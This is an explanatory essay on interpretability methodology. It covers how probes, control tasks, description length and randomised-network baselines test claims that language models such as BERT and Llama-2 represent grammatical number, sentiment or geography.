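# How reliable are claims about what an AI model represents internally?

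## What does it mean to say that a model represents something?

In the loosest sense, a neural network represents a property of its input when its internal activity differs depending on whether the property is present. Researchers have claimed that networks represent grammar, geography, the pieces on a game board, whether a statement is true and, in recent language models, whether someone is testing the model. These claims come from interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside AI systems. They matter for safety because a developer who could reliably read a model's internal states would not have to take its answers at face value. But "represents" covers several claims, and some need far more evidence than others.

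### Activations, layers and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates it, partly by using the lists of other tokens. The model then turns the final result into probabilities for a missing or next word. A token's list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation. In BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that fills in blanks in sentences, each activation has 768 numbers.

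In a model whose activations contain only three numbers, "the dog" might produce (1, 5, −2) at some layer and "the dogs" might produce (2, 5, 1). We can score each activation against a fixed pattern, (0.6, 0, 0.8), by multiplying each number in the activation by its counterpart in the pattern and adding the results. "The dog" scores 0.6 + 0 − 1.6 = −1, and "the dogs" scores 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. If other singular subjects also score below zero and other plural subjects score above it, the pattern is a direction for grammatical number.

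Researchers look for patterns across the whole list because a single number may not have a clear meaning by itself. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives a toy example. A network might store "noun" in the first of three positions, "singular" in the second and "animal" in the third, so that "noun" is (1, 0, 0). It could instead store "noun" as (0.5, −3, 2) and spread the other two concepts across all three positions in the same way. If the network's operations are linear, its outputs would be the same. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, which make some concepts line up with single positions, but a position can still respond to unrelated things, as when one unit in an image classifier responded to both lipstick and wild boars.

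### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. For example, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand sentences, labels each activation "singular" or "plural", trains the classifier on most of them and tests it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum, so its weights define a direction in activation space. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the peak of this work between 2016 and 2019, when it produced a long list of things that activations contain.

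Similarity scores compare two networks, or two layers of one network. The researcher records the activations of both on the same inputs and checks whether inputs that are close together in one are also close in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used score of this type. A high score indicates that the two sets of activations have a similar arrangement, but it doesn't identify which properties they represent or what function the arrangement serves.

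A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. Solinsky and Pakhomov used 32 times as many units as the activation has dimensions. Each unit, or latent, usually gets a short label based on the text that activates it. For example, researchers found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance to use an SAE, but someone has to judge the labels afterwards.

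These three tools only observe. An intervention changes activations while the model runs, to test whether the output changes. In the toy model, subtracting (0.6, 0, 0.8) four times from the activation for "the dogs" gives (−0.4, 5, −2.2), which scores −2 instead of 2. If the model then continues with "is" rather than "are", the direction affected which verb it produced.

### What a score is worth

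Researchers often report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for detectors built on activations. This is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose two plural subjects score 2 and 0.5 on the number direction, and two singular subjects score −1 and 0.7. The plural subject scores higher in three of the four plural–singular pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) applies AUROC to whole language models, measuring the chance that a model leans further towards plural verbs after a plural prompt than after a singular one. AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't determine how many false alarms a detector will raise, which also depends on the threshold its operator sets and how rare positive cases are.

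Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low, which nobody can tell without a comparison. If 85% of the test sentences have singular subjects, a probe that always answers "singular" gets 85% right. (AUROC avoids this problem, since a constant answer scores only 0.5.) Less obviously, probes can extract a good deal of information from networks with random weights, because the activations still carry traces of the input words. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with the scores from always giving the most common answer, from probing randomised networks, and from control tasks, whose random labels a probe can learn only by memorising.

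### Decodable, used, and capable of being wrong

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding works out how to test language models for three conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it (information), the system uses that information to perform its task (use), and the activations could, at least in principle, represent it incorrectly (misrepresentation). Harding offers these conditions as building blocks rather than a strict definition, and expects the evidence for each to come in degrees.

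Subject–verb agreement is a convenient test case because the correct verb form is rarely in doubt. In English, we write "the dog chases" but "the dogs chase", and another noun can come between the subject and the verb. In "the man with the children waves at us", the verb has to agree with "man", not "children".

**Information.** Grammatical number is easy to decode. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that linear probes on BERT remove nearly all uncertainty about the number of nouns and verbs, at every layer. Harding's measure here is mutual information,

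I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about a property Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, H(Z) is one bit. A probe's expected loss, which measures its error, cannot be lower than the uncertainty that truly remains. So a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits about number.

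Carrying information about something is a low bar for representing it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation, and notes that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The retina's output likewise contains the identity of whatever the eye is looking at, although extracting it takes a lot of further processing. Linear probes partly address this problem, since a later layer could plausibly compute the same kind of weighted sum, but they show only that the model could use the information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) concludes from a near-perfect cat classifier that the activations probably represent the cat, then retreats to the safer claim that they carry information about cats, which is the only one of the two claims that follows from the probe.

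To test whether a model uses information about grammatical number, Harding would erase that information from the activation, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. After the erasure, the two probabilities should be roughly equal. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its output has changed, but it still distinguishes singular from plural. An intervention aimed at number might also disrupt how the model matches nouns to verbs, which would make the probabilities roughly equal for the wrong reason.

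Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, came fairly close to this ideal. They trained a series of linear probes on BERT, each on what the previous ones had left over, and so obtained eight directions for number. They then replaced each activation h with

h − α(λ₁b₁ + … + λ₈b₈),

where the b's are the directions and the λ's are the activation's scores along them. Setting α to 1 erases number, and setting it to 2 reverses it, as in the toy example. The main results use α = 5, which is a much harder shove. Before the change, at layer 8, BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time. Afterwards it chose the *wrong* verb 84.6% of the time. Mere erasure would have left it near 50%, so BERT was acting on the reversed number. The operation also did little collateral damage. It had no effect on how well BERT predicted words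 other than nouns and verbs, while the same operation along eight random directions multiplied the model's perplexity on those words, a measure of how badly it predicts them, by 52.8 on average.

But a probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. In BERT's top layers, Hao and Linzen could change the verb only by intervening at the verb's own position, even though number can still be read from the noun in those layers. Similarly, in Pythia-70M, a small open model, Solinsky and Pakhomov found more latents that mark plural nouns than latents that affect the verb. They also found an asymmetry that a two-way probe would have hidden. Removing the plural latents produced singular verbs, but the corresponding singular latents had a weaker effect, as if the model marks plurals and treats singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results. Schiffman, working with six models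 of up to 32 billion parameters, could reverse number throughout freely generated text by flipping a single direction, and few other properties have such good evidence that models use them.

**Misrepresentation.** Suppose a direction in a model's activations responds to plural subjects and also to singular subjects with a plural noun nearby. If correlation alone determines what it represents, it represents "plural subject, or plural noun nearby", and neither response is an error. Baker and colleagues illustrate this problem with a brain area that responds to faces and, hypothetically, to electrical outlets that look like faces. To call the response to an outlet a mistake, we have to say what the response is for. Harding's answer depends on the task. An activation misrepresents whether the subject is singular or plural if correcting that information, and nothing else, improves the model's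 choice of verb.

An older experiment fits the description rather well. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) studied an LSTM, an earlier kind of language model that reads word by word. Probes on its upper layer recovered the subject's grammatical number 90% of the time when the model went on to prefer the correct verb, and 62% when it went on to prefer the wrong one. In the sentences where it preferred the wrong verb, probe accuracy dropped below chance after a misleading noun. This suggests that the model's state indicated the opposite number, since a state with no information about number should score about 50%. *Under the Hood* instead describes the information as gone at that point. The researchers then paused the network just after the subject, nudged its activations towards the correct number and let it continue. The model's accuracy on a set of difficult sentences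 rose from 78.1% to 85.4%.

This is suggestive, but Harding counts the method only as an approximation, because the nudge may also alter other properties. It is also unclear what the state is about. In correct English, "the subject is plural" and "the verb should be plural" are always true together, so a probe trained on ordinary sentences cannot separate them. Solinsky and Pakhomov report distinct latents for plural nouns, for plural main subjects and for producing a plural verb.

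Some philosophers would drop the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, instead requires that the system can exploit the information and that the state helps cause behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Accuracy and success don't always go together. A driver who keeps to the highways can rely on a map of Toronto that is wrong about everything else, and a perfect map will mislead somebody who reads it upside down. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) keeps the criterion and tests it by patching information about a property into an activation that lacks it, to see whether the model mistakes the input for one that has the property. A practical reason to side with Harding is that when a probe's reading disagrees with the facts, either the model represents the facts incorrectly or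 the probe has misread the model, and probe accuracy alone cannot settle which.

### Do language models have representations at all?

In machine learning, people often call any intermediate activation a "representation", and in that sense every network has representations. Philosophers disagree about whether representations in a stronger sense explain what language models do.

Some doubters hold that models recombine patterns from their training text. Yetman finds versions of this view in Bender and Koller (2020), Bender and colleagues (2021), which called language models "stochastic parrots", and Dentella and colleagues (2024). Taken as a claim about mechanism, it means the model is a huge look-up table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't contain 13 × 12, so the natural test is to give the model unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves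 in the board game Othello and withheld a quarter of the possible game tree. On ordinary games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, against 99.99% for a network trained without that gap. Other researchers gave a GPT model sixty examples of colour codes with their names and asked it to name new colours. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that the individual pairings were unlikely to match anything in the training text, the figure was 36%, against 13% when codes and names were paired at random.

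Yetman considers such results strongly suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right. A score of 36% is modest, and an Othello network is very different from a chatbot. Interventions do support the Othello case. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that changing the network's internal board changed its moves. A doubter can still answer that models retrieve *approximately*, by grouping a new input with similar old ones. Yetman replies that the categories used for this grouping would then be representations themselves.

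Other skeptics accept that models have internal structure but deny that it is about the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) warns against inferring that internal states are about a real domain merely because they mirror it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that networks with similar internal geometry may be responding to different properties of their input. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on the later Wittgenstein to argue that meaning lies in public practices of use and justification, and that enriching a system's internal states brings it no closer to meaning. These objections have little force against the claim that a model represents grammatical number, which is a property of the text itself, but more against the claim that it represents a city or its own situation.

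Harding also leaves room for an error theory, on which talk of models representing language is misleading, but finds the opposite view compelling. The interventions on number are hard to reconcile with an error theory about number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more broadly that a causal chain from representation to behaviour, even in a few cases, refutes the idea that models work only on the surface of text. It also finds that models represent more than they use and can fall back on patchy heuristics. They may rely on such heuristics for agreement. Language models still struggle with agreement in some complicated sentences that people also find difficult, and *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) suggests that they may be relying on narrower patterns there instead of a general rule.

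## If a probe can read out a property, does the credit belong to the model?

A probe has its own weights, which are trained while the model's stay fixed, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned instead of what the model represents. For example, a probe might give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on) using activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs. These activations contain 1,024 numbers, and a linear probe needs one weight per number per tag, or about 46,000 weights. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units needs about 1.07 million, which is more than the 950,000 words in the usual training set.

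A probe can memorise the label for each word. An activation for "dog" usually reveals that the word is "dog", so the probe can learn from its own training labels that "dog" is a noun. Memorising works well for parts of speech. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained a probe on ELMo's bottom layer, where a word has the same activation in every sentence, and the probe still tagged 93.7% of words correctly.

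### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested how much a probe could achieve by memorising. They assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawing common tags more often to keep the overall mix realistic, and gave the word that same tag in every sentence. If "the" drew "past-tense verb" and "dog" drew "adverb", then "the dog" was always labelled as a past-tense verb followed by an adverb. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising the tag for each word. They trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels, then tested it on new sentences.

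Grammar is no help here. The probe has to identify each word and recall its arbitrary tag, so it can only guess at words that were missing from its training set. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On ELMo's first layer above the bottom one, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
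| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real tags. But the large network learned random word labels almost as well as it learned English parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence about ELMo. The network could have memorised those tags, though this result doesn't show that it did. The linear probe provides better evidence, but its 71.2% accuracy on random labels still leaves room for doubt. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, mostly failed to help. It lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4 for the probe with two hidden layers.

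Hewitt and Liang also tried a harder task, in which the probe must find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task gave each word a random rule for whether to point to itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the random rules, for a selectivity of −0.7.

### Which layer knows more grammar?

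Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggests that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave the same ranking, with 97.2% accuracy on the first layer and 96.6% on the second. But its selectivity was higher on the second layer, and by a much larger margin (31.4 against 26.0).

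Their explanation is that the first layer is closer to the raw words, so a probe there can more easily identify the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. In the second layer the word is harder to identify, and the probe has to rely more on whatever ELMo has computed about grammar. An untrained network with the same bottom layer scored 96.3%, almost as high as ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

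This explanation is plausible, but the difference is only 0.6 points. The explanation also uses the control score as a measure of the layer, since the probe was the same in both cases, whereas the argument for control tasks used it as a measure of the probe.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the whole question was badly posed. If probing means estimating how much information activations carry about a property, we already know the answer. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical property and f any fixed computation. The data-processing inequality says

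I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S),

so processing a sentence cannot add information about its grammar. It can lose information, but BERT almost certainly gives every sentence different activations, and in principle someone could run the computation backwards and recover the sentence. The two sides are then equal. BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about the grammar of a sentence as the sentence does when printed on paper, and a perfect probe would teach us about English and nothing about BERT.

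On this view, a probe that extracts grammar is also no different from one that learns the task. A more accurate probe gives a tighter lower bound on the information present, so researchers should use the best one they can train, however large. Pimentel and colleagues asked why anyone would penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposed replacing control tasks with control functions, which degrade the activations but keep the labels unchanged. It replaced each BERT activation with a standard vector for the same word that ignores context, then measured how much more uncertainty about the word's part-of-speech tag remained. In English, the tags carry 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The context-free vectors left 0.39 bits and BERT left 0.23, a gain of about 4% of the total. For grammatical relations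 between words, where context matters more, the largest gain in any of eleven languages was 12%.

In six of the eleven languages, however, the estimated gain for parts of speech was slightly *negative*. In theory the gain cannot be negative, because a BERT activation determines which word it belongs to and so cannot contain less information than that word's context-free vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set. Their experiment was therefore sensitive to how hard the information is to extract, which the theory leaves out.

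The theorem is correct, but it concerns how much information a representation contains, and few people using probes were asking about that. An encrypted letter contains the same information as the original but is much harder to read. Pimentel and colleagues partly accept this point, and end their paper by urging the field to define ease of extraction properly.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction in the objection's own terms. A probe's expected loss equals

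H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q),

where R is the activation and the last term measures how far the probe's predictions q fall short of the best possible predictions p. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that has fitted the task well, and the loss alone cannot tell us which.

Zhu and Rudzicz also concluded that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent, and Belinkov repeats this in his review. The support for this claim looks weak. The derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's design the word determines the label, and the word can be recovered from the activation. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as strong agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion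 correlated about as weakly.

### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov had already proposed a way to measure the effort a probe needs. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow from the activations by a simple rule, Bob can learn it from a few examples, and Alice will need very few bits to send the rest.

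In the simpler of their two versions, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Both then train identical probes on what Bob has so far and use them to compress the next block, and so on. The total, called the description length, is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁).

Here K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the activations and labels in block i+1.

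For example, the labels of eight nouns, each singular or plural, can be encoded in blocks of two, two and four. Each of the first two labels takes one bit. A probe trained on them might give the correct answer a probability of 0.8 for each of the next two nouns, so each of those labels takes 0.32 bits. If the next probe gives 0.95 for each of the last four, each takes 0.07 bits. The total is about 2.9 bits, compared with 8 without a probe. With random labels, the first probe might give only 0.5 and the second 0.7, for a total of about 6.1 bits. After training on all eight nouns, a probe could label them perfectly in either case, so final accuracy might not distinguish the two.

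The same thing happens at scale. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the description lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. On the bottom layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their description length was much longer (302 kilobits against 173). The second version of the method counts the probe's own weights toward the description length and removes units the probe doesn't need. Starting from 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 55 and 35 for the real tags and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

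Description length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed could reverse which of ELMo's two upper layers had the higher accuracy, but the first layer always had the shorter description length. Selectivity ranks the two layers in the opposite order. The results are compatible because both parts of speech and word identity are easier to extract from the first layer, where the random tags also took fewer bits (515 kilobits, against 717 in the second). The first layer is therefore the better choice for finding where a property is most accessible, while the second is better for ruling out that the probe is acting as a dictionary.

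Description length still depends on the kind of probe. Voita and Titov got consistent results with probes of ten sizes, but all ten were ordinary neural networks with one or two hidden layers. A property that is easy for such a network to learn may be hard for the model's next layer to extract, or the reverse.

### Linear or nonlinear?

Much of this debate is about how powerful a probe should be. The usual argument for linear probes is that they memorise less and find information in a form that later layers could plausibly use. But a model may store some information in ways that a linear probe would miss. On Hewitt and Liang's harder grammatical task, neural network probes were the most accurate even after the researchers tuned every probe for selectivity. They reached 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the closest equivalent of a linear probe.

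More powerful probes can also make odd mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's network probe often labelled "Systems" a plural proper noun, when the correct tag was singular. Their linear probe did this much less. They suspect that the network probe found "plural" and "proper noun" separately in the activation and combined them itself, which would mean that the probe partly constructed the category. Pimentel and colleagues reply, correctly, that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, but this doesn't address whether it partly constructed the category.

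The choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe often matters less in practice than in theory. Belinkov mentions a few studies in which complex probes scored higher but ranked models and layers in the same order. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studied networks trained on formal problems such as tracking nested brackets, reports scores of 0.961 for a linear probe and 0.969 for a nonlinear one in a case where the information was present. In a case where the linear probe found little, the scores were 0.560 for the linear probe and 0.525 for the nonlinear one. It seems reasonable to start with a linear probe, try a nonlinear one if it fails, and hold the nonlinear probe to a stricter control.

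### What does a control task measure?

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, which uses random tags. If so, a probe should score about the same on the task whichever network supplies the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), using GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights. A neural-network probe scored 69.6% with the trained model and 45.7% with the random one. A linear probe scored 48.8% and 35.8%. Since the tags were arbitrary, the trained model must have made words easier to tell apart.

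Li and colleagues ran into this because their own method got a strange selectivity score. The method uses no separate classifier. It gives GPT-2 the question as text and trains only a short string of artificial inputs placed before that text. On the random copy, it tagged 13.1% of words correctly, barely more than the 12.6% from always giving the most common tag, so it could learn very little on its own. The neural-network probe tagged 47.9% correctly. Yet on the trained model, the new method had the lowest selectivity of the three (19.8, against 24.4 and 40.8), because it was also the best at the random tags.

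So low selectivity has at least two possible causes. The probe may be too powerful, or the activations may make word identity easy to read, which is not a defect in a language model. Any change that hides word identity will also raise selectivity, so a high score is weaker evidence that the activations genuinely encode the property than Barez and colleagues suggest. Selectivity is still useful for its original purpose, choosing between probes on the same activations. For comparing layers or models, the two accuracies are more informative than the difference between them.

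A probe's score always depends on both the model and the probe. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. Belinkov likewise thinks absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to support, but that good controls allow relative claims, such as that a property is easier to extract from one layer than from another.

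### What probe studies do now

Researchers still use control tasks. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked twelve properties through the training of two Pythia models and measured how decodable each property was by how far a probe beat its control. Others have adapted control tasks to test for different shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when transplanted into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, and probes trained on the real labels still beat it by an average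 of 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC.

Some controls are much weaker than they look. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled the labels of individual examples and reported that accuracy fell to 33%, which is chance for three classes. But even a very flexible probe would score at chance on unseen examples, because the shuffled labels follow no pattern. This test can catch a bug that leaks the answers, but not a probe that memorises. To detect memorising, Hewitt and Liang gave each word one fixed random label. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't suit its subject, character counting, and relies partly on the simplicity of a linear probe. That may be fine for counting characters, but Hewitt and Liang's linear probe learned 71% of their random word labels.

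Another problem is that control tasks were designed for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Most properties that matter for safety belong to whole prompts or conversations. For these, the danger is usually that examples with the property differ in some superficial way from examples without it. A probe for harmful requests, for instance, might only detect words like "kill" and "bomb".

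*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) controlled for vocabulary in two ways. The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos also trained a text classifier only on counts of short character sequences in the prompts, then tested it and the probes on types of prompt absent from the training data. Across four models, the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC, so they were detecting more than vocabulary.

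On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign requests that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, and a developer who had tested them only on XSTest would have missed this.

A text-only baseline can also show that a dataset is unsuitable for testing a probe. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tested whether probes can tell which texts a model saw in training. On WikiMIA, a popular test set for this, a classifier with no access to the model separated seen from unseen texts with about 86% accuracy, because the two groups come from different periods and differ in topic. Braun also found that subtracting such a baseline from the probe's score and crediting the model with the remainder can be very unreliable. In simulations with nothing to detect, a test based on the remainder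 raised a false alarm 3% of the time when the baseline used 96 features and 99% of the time when it used 1,200. The extra features made the baseline classifier less accurate, which made the probe look better by comparison.

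## Would the same method find the property in an untrained network?

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported that a standard analysis found activity in the salmon's brain cavity. The analysis divided the scan into 8,064 small cubes (voxels) and tested each one separately. It counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce such a strong signal less than once in a thousand tests, so noise should produce about eight active voxels. The scan showed 16, which isn't very surprising because neighbouring voxels share noise, which makes false positives cluster.

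When the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained. The simplest such correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Software for making such corrections was widely available, but Bennett and colleagues found that about a quarter of the relevant brain-scan studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected their results.

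*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) looks for the same kind of error in research on neural networks. A network with random weights has learned nothing about film reviews, but when the researchers gave a randomised BERT 300 sentences from reviews, parts of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests should remove these correlations. But a probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and the correction will not remove that result. The salmon's signal was noise that would not recur in a second scan, whereas a random network always responds to the same sentence in the same way, so a probe can find patterns in it that hold up on new sentences.

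### Comparing a model with random copies of itself

The paper therefore proposes a different comparison. Researchers train the same kind of probe on the real model and on B copies with randomised weights, then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

If training made no difference, the trained model would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking with B random networks, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.0099. The p-value stays below the usual 5% threshold if up to four random networks match or beat the model (p = 5/101), but not if five do (p = 6/101).

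Without the 1s in the formula, the p-value would be zero whenever no random network matched the model. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why this is a problem. If geneticists test 30,000 genes against 1,000 random shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if none has any effect, and a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple tests.

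Probing every layer of a model raises the same issue on a smaller scale. BERT's standard version has twelve layers, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0042. No layer could meet that threshold with only 100 random networks, however well it scored, and a researcher would need at least 239. Comparing the model's best layer with the best layer of each random network takes only one test, so it requires fewer random networks.

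### Sentiment and parts of speech

For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probes all did much better than guessing, but at no layer were the results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 randomised copies of BERT. The gap between BERT and the random copies widened in the later layers, so training may have added something that a larger experiment might detect. The random copies do well because a probe can still pick out words such as "wonderful" that tend to appear in positive reviews.

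The second experiment probed for parts of speech in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers. Only those layers significantly beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Word identity explains much of the random networks' accuracy, as it did for Hewitt and Liang's untrained network.

### Isn't the information in a random network real?

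One could argue that these probe results are still correct. A random network preserves information about its input, so a probe can correctly read sentiment from it, and BERT may represent sentiment as well as people thought.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that BERT's other layers also contain information about parts of speech, and recommends measuring how much the trained model adds to the random one. Both networks meet Harding's first condition, which is carrying information. But people who say that BERT represents sentiment usually mean that it learned to, and a score that random weights can match doesn't support that claim. Such a score doesn't refute the claim either, since BERT might use information that is no easier to decode than it was before training.

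In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), a method for finding meaningful features scored 0.60 to 0.68 AUROC on randomised copies of three language models, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 on the trained models. The random copies scored above chance because words with similar input embeddings (the lists of numbers the model starts from) remain similar after random layers have mixed them. When the method searched the random networks without labels, it found only one feature among 600 candidates, which responded to an incoherent group of words including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". Training matters a great deal for some findings but hardly at all for others. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a probe for how drug-like a molecule is scored 0.586 on a trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one.

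The comparison can also underrate the trained model, because a layer may discard details of the input while adding something new, and so score no higher overall. Hewitt and colleagues introduced a remedy called conditional probing in 2021, which Garg (2026) describes in *How High Is 0.6?*. One probe gets only the baseline information, and another gets the baseline plus the model's activations. The difference between their scores measures how much the activations add.

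### Do language models represent space and time?

A well-known claim about geography shows what such comparisons can change. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. They measured success by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average).

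Probes on the largest Llama-2 model predicted locations with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score for always guessing the average location. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died, with an R² of 0.835. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that their evidence favoured the view that language models learn coherent representations of the real world rather than "superficial statistics".

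*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the test for places on Pythia-160m, a far smaller model. This time the researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and 100 sets of random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the end of the network the difference was about 25 times the standard deviation across the random networks, which rules out luck. The random networks differ very little from each other, so even a small improvement can be this many standard deviations.

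The layers contribute much more in bigger models. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that the input embeddings of Llama-2-7B, averaged over each name, gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. A later layer gave 0.88 for both.

Some of the 0.88 has a simpler explanation. Barenholtz also tested vectors that a much simpler method had learned from Wikipedia, one fixed vector per article. These reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places, but their median error was 2,448 km, compared with 758 km for Llama. The comparison somewhat favours the simpler method, because each vector already belongs to the right place, while Llama has to identify the place from its name.

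*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains why simple methods do so well. Suppose that how often two places appear together in text, relative to how common each name is, depends only on the distance between them. Word vectors learned from those frequencies will then have a regular geometry from which a linear probe can recover the places' coordinates. If so, the statistics contain a rough map of the world, and "superficial statistics" and such a map are not really alternatives.

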